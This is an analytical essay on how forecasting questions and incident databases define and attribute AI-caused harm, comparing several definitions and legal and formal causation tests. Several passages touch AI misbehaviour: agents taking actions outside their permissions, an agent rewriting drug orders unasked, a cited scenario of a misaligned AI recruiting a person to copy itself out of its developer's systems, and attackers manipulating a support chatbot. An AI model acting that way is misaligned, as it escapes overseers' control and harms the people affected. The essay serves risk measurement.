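Resolvers may not be able to find out what anyone intended. Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between true accidents and deliberate harm. Outsiders generally can't see how developers and operators made their decisions, so she assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. This works for her study, but it could bias a forecasting question, because criminals try to hide their involvement. A resolver with the same default would count an attack as a malfunction if the criminal's role was never discovered.

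*The Missing Boundary* (2026) avoids this problem by defining loss of control through actions and permissions. Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ the action that the agent takes, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ the set of actions that the operator has authorised in that state. The agent's action produces an externally observable change, $\Delta(s_t, a_t)$. Loss of control occurs if, at some time $t$,

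$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset,$$

and no safeguard interrupts the change. In other words, the agent did something it had no permission to do, and this had a real effect. Considering a forbidden action isn't enough, and neither is attempting one that the system blocks.

If the hospital let its agent schedule deliveries but not change doses, the resolver would need only the list of permissions and the log showing that the agent changed 1 mg to 10 mg, and wouldn't have to guess what the agent was trying to do. But if the hospital had let the agent edit any drug order, the fatal change would be authorised and wouldn't count as a loss of control, even though nobody wanted it. The test therefore depends on how well operators write their permissions, and I expect many to be far too general. It also doesn't show whether an outsider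 tricked the agent into breaking its limits, so a question about malfunctions would still need a rule about misuse.

The company-agent question is easier to apply because the answer depends mainly on the instructions. If they weren't meant to be harmful, it doesn't matter how closely the agent followed them. The hospital manager's careless instruction to round up every dose would therefore not disqualify the death. The evidence only has to show that each condition is more likely than not to be met.

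### Finding a negligent person

The exclusion for negligence may leave few cases. After a major accident, investigators can usually find someone who skipped a test, ignored a warning or deployed a system too early. If any such failure disqualifies an event, the Metaculus questions could resolve No even after several serious malfunctions.

Hoffmann finds that AI failures and failures of human oversight do occur together. In one case, a testing organisation used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English test. The system flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Human reviewers failed to act on this obvious sign of a malfunction and declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The UK government cancelled visas based on the results.

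In other cases, it is hard to say who was negligent. US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system had handed control back less than one second before impact. Drivers could do little in that time, though some may have stopped paying attention earlier. The investigators also partly blamed the manufacturers' design choices. A resolver who decided that the driver was not negligent might still exclude the crash because the manufacturer was.

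One solution is to consider how serious the human failure was. The creator of the disaster series on Manifold suggested this when a trader asked whether he would count a pandemic started by a pathogen that a laboratory had designed using AI. He hadn't decided, but he would be less inclined to count it if there had been a clear human blunder or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more inclined if the AI's work was the reason the pathogen was so infectious and deadly. These considerations are sensible, but traders can't know how he would weigh them.

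Potts uses a simpler rule, which counts negligence and excludes only deliberate harm. This rule is probably better, because operators will sometimes be careless and a forecast of malfunctions should reflect how people really use AI. The rogue-AI question also creates a strange incentive, because the same disaster could count if the operators had never investigated the danger, but not if they had written a report about it and gone ahead anyway.

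Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* does the opposite, excluding incidents caused by user or operator error but counting misuse. A question can therefore exclude negligence without excluding misuse, and question writers should decide on each separately.

### When misuse does the most damage

A question that counts only malfunctions could also miss the largest disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, who rated 24 risks over three rounds. The five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years included weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and the concentration of power, none of which requires a malfunction.

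Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected harm from cyberattacks and infrastructure errors, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate weaponisation and transport accidents less often. But cyberattacks and military systems can also involve misuse, so we can't tell from these answers how much of the risk comes from malfunctions.

Scale may explain part of the difference. The panel's threshold was 50 deaths, whereas the survey's example of a catastrophe was more than 1 million. Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm to humanity, because of ordinary safety engineering such as testing. If they are right, mistakes could account for many disasters with a hundred deaths but few with a million. The malfunction definition would then miss a larger share of the total harm as the threshold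 rises.

Forecasters can ask about misuse separately. For example, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question resolved No. Separate questions show which kind of harm people expect, which a single total does not.

The answers to separate questions about malfunction and misuse may not add up to the whole risk. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's systems. If this led to a disaster, a resolver might exclude it from the malfunction question because a person deliberately helped, and from the misuse question because the AI came up with the plan.

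## Any harm in which an AI system is implicated

If forecasters ask separate questions about malfunction and misuse, a disaster that a misaligned AI and a criminal cause together could count under neither. The editors of the AI Incident Database would still count it as an incident, because they ask whether an AI system helped to cause the harm and don't need to know whether the AI or the criminal initiated it.

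Atherton and McGregor set out the database's current rules in Version 2 of its editorial guide, dated October 1, 2026. They define an AI incident as an event in which people, property or the environment allegedly suffered harm or near harm and "an AI system is implicated". A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the sole or dominant cause.

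### Five questions for each report

When editors receive a report, they ask five questions about it:

- Did a specific event happen, or a series of events that someone could trace? A general trend or criticism isn't enough.
- Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may remain unknown.
- Did the AI help to produce the harm?
- Who or what suffered harm, or came credibly close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

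Editors judge the AI's role by considering whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A system can contribute through a wrong output, a failure to detect something, a harmful recommendation or an action it carries out itself. It can also contribute by doing what a criminal wants, such as imitating a relative's voice on the phone.

In the hospital example, the code version doesn't qualify, because a unit-conversion program has none of the capabilities that Atherton and McGregor associate with AI, such as prediction or pattern recognition. The OCR, advice and agent versions should qualify, and so should the version in which the nurse wants the patient dead. Editors can treat the model, the staff who use it and the hospital's procedures as parts of one AI system, so they don't have to decide whether the model or the nurse chose the dose.

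The definition therefore covers harm regardless of blame, intention or the sophistication of the technology, but it requires a causal link between the AI system and the harm. An accident doesn't qualify just because somebody had used AI. For example, an outage doesn't count if the programmer would have written the same bug without autocomplete.

### Stories that are only about AI

In one of the guide's examples, a company's AI programme exposes employee data because of conventional access controls. Atherton and McGregor place this case outside the database's scope because no AI component caused the exposure, even though the employees may suffer harm and the programme exists because of AI. They would include a case in which attackers manipulate a support chatbot into giving them someone's account, because the chatbot's own authority makes the theft possible.

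Editors also exclude routine downtime, even when thousands of people complain that a chatbot is unavailable, because the number of complaints doesn't show that anyone suffered more than inconvenience. An outage qualifies if it has a documented serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care or causing material financial loss.

A model error generally doesn't count as an incident if nobody relied on it. For example, if a language model invents a court case and a lawyer deletes the citation while drafting a brief, there is usually no incident. If the lawyer files the brief with the citation in it, there is one, and it can still qualify if the lawyer later corrects the filing. The model made the same error both times, so the database is a poor guide to how often models make things up, but a better one to which errors get past the people who should catch them.

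Atherton and McGregor treat deepfakes similarly. A deceptive video that researchers make in a laboratory is usually an "issue", a separate category for risks, while one that somebody circulates to defraud investors is an incident. Clearly labelled satire generally doesn't count as an incident. For political attack images, editors look for a documented effect on a person, an institution or the political process, because being misleading or offensive isn't enough to qualify.

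These exclusions are presumptions. Editors can override one if a source documents a concrete event that meets the tests for causation and harm.

### Near harm, issues and variants

An event can be an incident even if nobody was hurt. It counts as near harm if the AI helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually isn't near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

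In the hospital, if a pharmacist happens to notice the agent's tenfold overdose and stops the order, the event counts as near harm. If the agent's own dose limit blocks the order, there is probably no incident. This rule keeps routine safety stops out of the archive, but it also leaves out evidence of how often the safeguards are triggered, which the hospital would want to know before relying on them.

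An issue is a harm or near harm that has yet to happen or that nobody has detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), when the database held more than 300 incidents and a backlog of reports that didn't qualify. They drew an analogy with computer security, where experts record a vulnerability separately from an event in which it exposes data. In a blog post about the paper, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system. They classed this as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

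One hard case in the paper was the facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but none documented a misidentification. McGregor and colleagues considered treating the system's existence as a violation of privacy and equal treatment. But the human guards might have imposed the same harms without it, in which case the AI wouldn't have been necessary to cause them. Classifying the reports as "issues" meant that editors didn't have to reject them.

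The same paper introduced variants, which are further incidents involving the same system, with similar causes and harms. Each misidentification at the checkpoints would be a variant, so editors wouldn't have to investigate and classify every one from scratch. If one faulty system killed a patient in each of a hundred hospitals, the database might hold one incident and 99 variants. Atherton and McGregor also let editors create separate incidents where grouping would hide important differences between events.

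The definitions have changed only slightly since 2022. The definition of an incident now mentions people, property and the environment, and the definition of an issue includes potential near harm. A variant once had to have "the same causative factors" as the original incident, but substantially similar factors are now enough.

The change to the causal test may matter more. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues referred to a requirement that the incident would not occur without an AI system. Editors now ask whether the specific harm would *probably* have occurred in *substantially the same way* without one. This could help the checkpoint reports qualify, though editors would still need a specific event. Guards without facial recognition could still stop people but probably couldn't invade their privacy in the same way.

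### The OECD's scale, from hazard to disaster

The OECD's definition is at least as broad. According to *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Use includes intentional misuse, so a successful deepfake scam qualifies even if the software did not malfunction.

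Perset and Aranda grade events by severity:

- An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident but hasn't caused harm.
- An AI incident has caused harm.
- A serious AI incident has caused a death, serious damage to health or property, or something comparable.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

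The OECD classifies near misses as hazards. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database can record an incident, but the OECD would call it a hazard. The two organisations' incident totals would therefore measure different things even if both searched for cases equally thoroughly.

The OECD's definition also covers the development of AI systems. Perset and Aranda say a company could cause harm before releasing a model, for instance by infringing copyright when it trains the model on proprietary information. The AI Incident Database's editors don't accept an event merely because someone collected data for AI training. The exposure of the employee data might therefore count as an incident under the OECD's definition if the company had gathered the data to develop an AI system, but it falls outside the database.

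The OECD's disaster category has no threshold for deaths or money, although it resembles the events that forecasters ask about. One patient death in each of a hundred hospitals would reach Eterevsky's figure of 100 deaths, but might not be a disaster, because each community could probably cope with its loss. A long power cut that overwhelms one town could be a disaster with far fewer deaths. The OECD's wording also covers a "series of events", so several small incidents can together amount to a serious one, whereas Eterevsky excludes cumulative damage from multiple incidents.

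The OECD's definitions are deliberately flexible. *Name it to tame it* explains that they should give regulators a shared point of reference while each jurisdiction decides which incidents and hazards to address. The writer of a forecasting question could borrow the wording but would have to add a threshold.

The OECD also applies its definitions to the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The models also label each article, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labelled an incident is therefore relabelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so if investigators blame an AI months after a crash, the coverage is likely to appear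 as a separate event.

### Serious incidents in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses a definition close to the OECD's. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to this definition.

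The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 lists ordinary faults, including misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime, as possible incidents. Whether an incident is serious depends on its consequences. Property damage can be serious if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price and the owner can no longer use the property as intended. Under this guidance, an AI that wrecks a delivery van might cause a serious incident, whereas Eterevsky's question requires $1 billion of damage if nobody dies.

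The European Commission draft covers less misuse than the OECD paper. It limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Shutting off a hospital's agent at the wrong moment might be foreseeable, but an elaborate murder plot probably isn't.

Providers also don't have to report everything that meets the definition. Article 73 of the Act, which contains the main reporting duty, covers only high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission draft notes that a separate article requires providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers of high-risk systems have up to 15 days to report after they learn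 of a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable likelihood that the AI caused the harm is enough to require a report.

The Act's reporting requirements have large gaps, however. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon wouldn't have to be reported under it. For high-risk AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. If an AI inside an infusion pump gave a patient a fatal overdose, the death would fit the definition of a serious incident, but Article 73 wouldn't require the manufacturer to report it as a death.

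The reporting rule for high-risk systems takes effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed obligations for high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Because the rule covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before then.

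The table shows how the three definitions would probably treat some of these cases. The EU column concerns the definition of a serious incident, not the duty to report one.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent changes a dose and the patient dies | Incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| A pharmacist stops the agent's order in time | Incident, as near harm | Hazard | Not a serious incident |
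| A nurse uses a chatbot's advice to murder a patient | Incident | Serious incident | Depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable |
| Researchers find a weakness that nobody has exploited | Issue | Hazard | Not a serious incident |
| An AI programme exposes data through conventional access controls | Outside scope | Possibly an incident, as harm from development | Probably not a serious incident |

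### The case for recording widely

The main argument for a broad definition is that it can reveal patterns across cases that individually look like human error. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same language model, and in each one a nurse follows its bad dosing advice. Each hospital investigates its case and concludes that the nurse should have checked the dose. A database that accepted only cases in which the AI was primarily at fault might contain none of these, and nobody would notice that the same model had given the same advice a hundred times.

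Editors can remove a case from an analysis later, but they may not be able to recover one that nobody recorded. The known facts also change as investigations continue. McGregor and colleagues similarly argue that companies may be more willing to disclose a problem if they don't have to accept from the start that it was an incident. The authorities can classify it afterwards.

Different users also need different cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including discovering new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance. An insurer that covers fraud would want to know about voice-cloning scams, although nothing malfunctioned. A developer of hospital software would want to know when an OCR model misread handwriting, even if the model was far too simple to count in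 a forecasting question about advanced AI.

Narrow systems and deliberate misuse can also do serious harm. The voice-recognition system that led the UK government to cancel students' visas was built for a single task. One of the European Commission's examples of indirect harm is a recruitment system that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, before the employer sees their applications. A definition that required an advanced AI or a dramatic loss of control would exclude both cases.

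Recording incidents widely takes more of editors' limited time, which is why the AI Incident Database groups repeated events as variants. The European Commission restricts reports to serious incidents because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that require no action. This restriction makes sense for a regulator that must respond to each report, but a public archive can keep more minor cases, since most of them need no response.

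### Using broad records for a strict question

Before a forecaster can use a count from a broad database to answer a strict question, someone has to check which entries meet the question's definition. An incident may involve a narrow model, a careful human reviewer or a criminal, any of which could disqualify it under one of the stricter definitions.

The database's structure makes this easier. Atherton and McGregor have separate fields for the developer that built the AI, the deployer that used it, the parties harmed and the systems involved. In the hospital's agent version, the developer might be an AI company and the deployer would be the hospital. Editors would enter the product's name and a general class, such as "AI agent systems", in the systems field. A researcher could then find cases involving agents without also retrieving every misread form.

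Editors are supposed to use that class only if there is evidence that the system carried out consequential tasks in several steps. A company's description of its product as an "agent" isn't enough. This is useful for a strict question, because a researcher can learn something from the label about what the AI did. But editors don't have to add missing system labels when they revise an old record, so a search by class could miss earlier cases.

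The fields are less useful for determining intention and human review. The deployer field can contain a term such as "scammers", which makes misuse obvious. But the nurse who carelessly follows a chatbot's advice and the nurse who uses it to commit murder could both be listed there only as nurses. None of the four fields shows whether an engineer read an AI's bridge design before signing it. A resolver would have to read the underlying reports, which may not include this information.

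The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed a classification, described in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, that separates harm that occurred from harm that might occur. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's work and scores the severity of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

A classification of 100 records in the AI Incident Database also covers intention, labeling 72 as accidents, four as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. For 44 of the records, it is unclear even whether harm occurred or was narrowly avoided. These records are a small part of the database and may not be typical, but they suggest that sorting the records again would leave many cases undecided, however good the categories.

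Atherton and McGregor allow editors to create one incident record for a whole campaign and another for an important event within it. For example, a large fraud operation and its most costly theft might have separate records. Both are useful to someone searching the archive, but a researcher who added their losses together would count the theft twice.

These problems matter most for estimating how often strict incidents happen. They matter less for resolving a question about a major disaster, because very few events come close to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A resolver could use the database to find those few and then read the reports on each.

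## The counterfactual test: would the harm have happened without the AI?

A resolver who finds an AI system somewhere in the history of a large disaster still has to decide whether the AI made a difference. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the agent version of the hospital example, the patient would have received 1 mg and lived if the agent had left the order alone, so the agent counts as a cause under this test.

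The counterfactual test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. The resolver has to imagine it, and the answer depends on what they assume.

### Three wordings

Eterevsky's general rule on Manifold is that the incident "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved". He doesn't specify how sure of this a resolver must be. He words his cyberattack example more strictly, saying the attack "shouldn't be possible without the AI involvement".

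"Impossible" is a much stricter test than "would not have happened". Suppose an AI breaks into a big email service over a weekend and causes an outage. A team of skilled people could have done the same in six months, but nobody was planning to. The outage meets the general rule because it would not have happened without the AI, but it doesn't fit the example because it was possible without the AI.

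The AI Incident Database's test is more lenient because it includes the words "probably" and "substantially the same way". A scammer who clones a relative's voice might have robbed the same victim with an ordinary phone call, but not in the same way, so the case can still qualify. Atherton and McGregor call the test a practical question that is "usually sufficient", so editors have room to depart from it.

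Their guide also contains a second version of the test, which gives a different result when the evidence is thin. In the checklist for new submissions, editors proceed if the harm probably would *not* have occurred in substantially the same way. An editor who has no idea what would have happened can't say this, so the case fails. It passes under the first version because the editor also can't say that the harm probably would have occurred.

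The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the strictest of the three definitions for a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) reused it in interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Extinction means that the world's population falls below 5,000, and it is due to AI if AI was "the direct or proximate cause of the deaths". In law, a proximate cause is one close enough to the harm to justify holding someone responsible for it. The definition includes events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" AI's substantial involvement within the year before the event.

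"Extremely unlikely" is a much stricter standard than "probably not". If a war would have had a 30% chance of breaking out without AI, an editor could say it probably wouldn't have happened, but not that it was extremely unlikely.

In another passage, McCaslin and colleagues call AI "a proximate cause" rather than "the" proximate cause. The difference in wording could matter if an AI and a government's blunder together led to the deaths. lbiii (2024) asked Metaculus users the extinction question in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, and an October 2025 copy shows a 2% forecast from 76 people.

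### What takes the AI's place

All three wordings leave open what, if anything, replaces the AI in the world without it. Under the removal baseline nothing does, while under the replacement baseline a person or conventional software does its job.

Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian. If we remove the AI, the car never makes the trip and the pedestrian lives, so the crash passes the but-for test. If we replace the AI with a human driver, the driver might have braked in time or hit the pedestrian too. Atherton and McGregor ordinarily accept such collisions as incidents without comparing the car with a human driver, so in effect they use the removal baseline.

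The two baselines can differ greatly over a whole fleet. Imagine that self-driving cars cover a billion miles and kill eight people, and that human drivers would have killed 12 over the same miles. Three of the victims would have died either way. There are then three defensible answers to how many deaths the AI caused:

- On the removal baseline, it caused eight.
- On the replacement baseline, taking each crash separately, it caused five, because a human driver would have avoided five of the eight.
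- On the replacement baseline, taking the fleet as a whole, it prevented four, because 12 people would have died instead of eight.

A government deciding whether to allow the cars needs the third answer. A resolver counting deaths towards a threshold probably needs one of the others, since most people would say that a car killed the person it ran over, however many other people it saved.

The removal baseline works badly when the AI does a job that someone has to do. An aircraft without a pilot doesn't take off, so every crash with an AI pilot passes the counterfactual test, even one in which birds destroy both engines and no pilot could have saved the plane. If the baseline is a human pilot instead, that crash fails the test, as it should.

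Eterevsky uses the replacement baseline in his military example, where a strike counts only if it wouldn't have happened under manual control. A strike on a school doesn't count if faulty intelligence put the school on the target list and a human operator would have attacked it too. A strike on a school bus does count if the AI mistook the bus for a missile launcher and an operator would have noticed the mistake. The resolver still has to decide what kind of operator to assume, because an exhausted conscript with four seconds to decide makes more mistakes than a rested expert. Armies may also use AI where no person could react in time, in which case manual control would mean no strike at all.

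In the bomb example, Eterevsky compares terrorists using ChatGPT with the same terrorists using a manual. His ruling depends on what they "could also do from a manual", which may not be what they would have done. Some people would give up on a 300-page chemistry text but follow instructions from a chatbot that kept answering their questions. Their attack would not have happened without the AI, even though the information was available elsewhere.

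Suppose, in the bomb example, that a bomb from the manual would have killed 30 people and ChatGPT's design kills 110. The attack exceeds Eterevsky's threshold of 100 deaths, but ChatGPT added only 80. He doesn't specify whether all the deaths count or only the added ones. Counting only the added deaths seems fairer if the purpose is to measure what AI adds, though it requires estimating how many people a bomb that nobody built would have killed.

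#### Failures to act

Neither baseline handles an AI's failure to act very well. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and it misses one that kills a patient. The patient would also have died if the hospital had no checker, so the AI doesn't count as a cause under the removal baseline.

Atherton and McGregor avoid this result by removing only the omission, not the whole system. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the checker had caught the error. This makes sense for a database about AI failures, but the test is easy to pass. A missed warning would count even if no pharmacist could have spotted the problem.

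#### Using the ordinary rate as a baseline

McCaslin and colleagues partly avoid the problem in a question about people losing control over their lives to AI systems. One way the question can resolve Yes is if AI prevents at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. For comparison, they note that about 2.5% of voting-age people in the US can't vote because of felony convictions.

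If election officials merely had an AI apply the existing felony rules, the total would stay below the threshold. A threshold well above the ordinary rate therefore partly substitutes for a replacement baseline, so the resolver doesn't have to work out what officials would have done. But this only works for harms whose ordinary rate is known, and a country that already excluded 6% of its citizens could reach the threshold without the AI changing anything.

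### Two causes, or one in reserve

Choosing a baseline doesn't resolve cases where something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose an AI agent that runs a power grid switches off a major line at the same moment that a storm brings down another. Either loss alone would have blacked out the city, so neither the agent nor the storm passes the but-for test, which leaves the blackout with no cause.

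A similar problem arises when something else would have caused the harm if the AI hadn't. For example, an AI attack takes down an email service at noon. A criminal gang had already broken in and was going to do the same at 12:05, but gave up when it found the service offline. The outage would have happened without the AI, so under the test the AI didn't cause it, even though the AI carried out the only attack.

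PastPaperHero's *Negligence*, a revision guide for the bar exam, explains that US courts often use a "substantial factor" test when several causes would each have been sufficient to cause the harm. The test gives a sensible answer for the storm, since both line failures were plainly substantial, but it is little help to a resolver deciding what counts as "substantial" in a less obvious case.

#### Wright's NESS test

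In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more precise fix for the counterfactual test, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually existed and together were enough to produce the result.

The disconnected power line, the city's demand for electricity and the lack of spare capacity were together enough to cause the blackout. Demand and the lack of spare capacity would not have been enough if the agent hadn't switched off the line, so the agent is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the storm. In the email outage, the AI's attack belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to cause the outage, but the gang's attack does not because it never took place.

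The NESS test can also count contributions that hardly matter. Suppose a hundred companies' AI agents all increase their electricity use in the same minute, and any 60 of them, but no fewer, would have overloaded the grid. Each agent is necessary to some set of 60, so the test counts all hundred as causes, although the grid would still have failed if any one of them had not increased its use. This works if the question is whether AI in general caused the blackout, but it is misleading if the resolver has to name one system at fault.

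#### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, developed a formal theory in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They describe a situation with variables and with equations that show how each variable depends on others. Halpern's 2015 revision, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, is easier to state. Suppose that $X$ actually had the value $x$ and the outcome $Y$ had the value $y$. Then $X=x$ is a cause of $Y=y$ if there is a set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$, such that

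$$X \leftarrow x' \ \text{ and } \ W \leftarrow w \quad \text{together give} \quad Y \neq y.$$

The arrows mean that we set a variable to a value and ignore whatever would normally determine it. If $X$ consists of several variables, there must also be no smaller group of them that would suffice.

In the email case, let $A$ be 1 if the AI attacks, $G$ be 1 if the gang attacks, and $O$ be 1 if there is an outage. The gang attacks only if the AI doesn't, so $G = 1 - A$, and either attack causes an outage. In reality, $A=1$, $G=0$ and $O=1$. The plain but-for test sets $A$ to 0, which makes $G$ equal 1, so the outage still happens. Halpern's definition lets us hold $G$ at 0, because the gang did not in fact attack. Setting $A$ to 0 now prevents the outage, so the AI's attack caused it.

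In the storm case, however, removing the agent's action doesn't prevent the blackout, even if we hold the storm at its actual value. The 2015 definition therefore doesn't count the action as a cause by itself. It counts the action and the storm together as a cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". The 2005 definition counts each as a cause in its own right. A forecasting question that used the 2015 definition would have to specify whether being part of a cause is enough.

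These repairs also depend on what we mean by "the AI". If another company's agent, rather than the storm, had switched off the second line, removing either agent alone would not have prevented the blackout, but removing both would have. The plain but-for test therefore works here if it refers to AI in general, as the extinction question does, but fails if it refers to one system at a time, which is the more natural reading of Eterevsky's "the AI".

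Whether the counterfactual should include the gang's attack depends on what a forecaster wants to know. A forecaster interested in what AI systems do should leave the attack out, because the AI did take down the service. One who wants to know how much worse off AI made the world should include it, and will conclude that the AI made the outage happen five minutes earlier.

### Causes that are too remote

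The but-for test can also count far too many incidents as AI-caused. Suppose a hospital's AI booking system gives a patient an appointment on Tuesday, and the patient dies because a nurse misreads a label and injects ten times the correct dose. With a Wednesday appointment, the patient would have seen another nurse and lived. The booking system therefore passes the but-for test, although it worked correctly and nobody would blame it for the death.

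The more sophisticated definitions don't help, as the table shows.

| Did the AI's action cause the harm? | But-for test | NESS test | Halpern's 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent and the storm each cut a line that was enough to black out the city | No | Yes | Part of a cause |
| The AI takes down a service just before a gang would have | No | Yes | Yes |
| The AI books the appointment at which a nurse gives a fatal dose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

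Wright accepts this result because he treats causation and responsibility as separate questions. In his view, the booking did contribute to the death, and a further rule is needed to explain why it doesn't create responsibility.

The extinction question uses a one-year limit for this purpose, but that wouldn't exclude the booking if it happened the day before. The question would have to rely on the word "substantial" to exclude it. The limit can also exclude much more important contributions. Suppose an AI designs a deadly pathogen, a terrorist group keeps it in a freezer for 18 months, and people then release it without any further help from AI. The design was essential to the deaths, but it falls outside the one-year limit.

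The answer also depends on which event the year is counted back from. If the group releases the pathogen eight months after the AI designs it, the design falls within a year of the release. But if the population takes another two years to drop below 5,000, the design doesn't fall within a year of that drop. Counting back from the release is the more natural reading, but the definition is unclear.

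The opposite problem will grow as people use AI for more things. By 2090, AI might run most farms, power stations and government offices. It would then be hard to find a major event that would have happened without AI's involvement in the preceding year, and removing all AI might itself be a catastrophe. The resolver would have to decide whether AI was substantially involved in the events that led to the deaths, beyond keeping society running.

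The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, leaves the limit to judgement in its model bill on strict liability (liability without proof of fault). The bill covers the developers of a base model and those who later modify or release it. It excludes people whose contributions were so remote in time or function that no reasonable factfinder could consider them a proximate cause. This handles the frozen pathogen better than a one-year cut-off does. But forecasters would have to guess where the resolver will draw the line, without the months of evidence a court can hear about what is too remote.

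In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015), Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock instead rank causes partly by how far they depart from what is normal. This explains why people would name the injection of ten times the dose as the cause, rather than the routine booking of the appointment. A resolver could reasonably use this ranking to choose between candidate causes. It is awkward for AI, though, because what is normal changes. If hospital agents often rewrite drug orders without asking, a fatal rewrite may start to seem less like a cause, even though the agent is no less dangerous.

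### Harm compared with a default

Some researchers have used counterfactuals to measure harm, so that an AI system can account for it when choosing what to do. *Counterfactual Harm* (Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, 2022) starts with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but doctors would prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment.

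Comparing survival rates can't reveal this difference. Among 100 patients, the second treatment kills 20. If it kills regardless of who would have recovered untreated, about ten of those 20 would have lived. Richens and colleagues measure such harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. In simplified form, the harm from action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

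$$h(a,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;U(y_{\bar a})-U(y)\}\;\big|\;a,y\big],$$

where $\bar a$ is the default action, $y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced, and $U$ is how good an outcome is. The maximum ensures that only losses count, so the patients whom the second treatment saves don't cancel out the ten it harms. With a human driver as the default, the self-driving fleet would get a harm score of five deaths, even though it saves four lives overall.

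Richens and colleagues applied their method to data from a randomised drug trial. They found that the usual practice of choosing a dose by its average effect led to unnecessarily harmful doses. Their method led to much less harmful doses that worked about as well.

The formula makes the baseline explicit but doesn't determine what it should be. In its basic form, it can also understate harm when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the hospital's agent gives a patient a fatal dose shortly before a nurse intent on killing the patient would have done the same. If the default is that the agent leaves the order alone, the patient dies anyway, so the agent's measured harm is close to zero.

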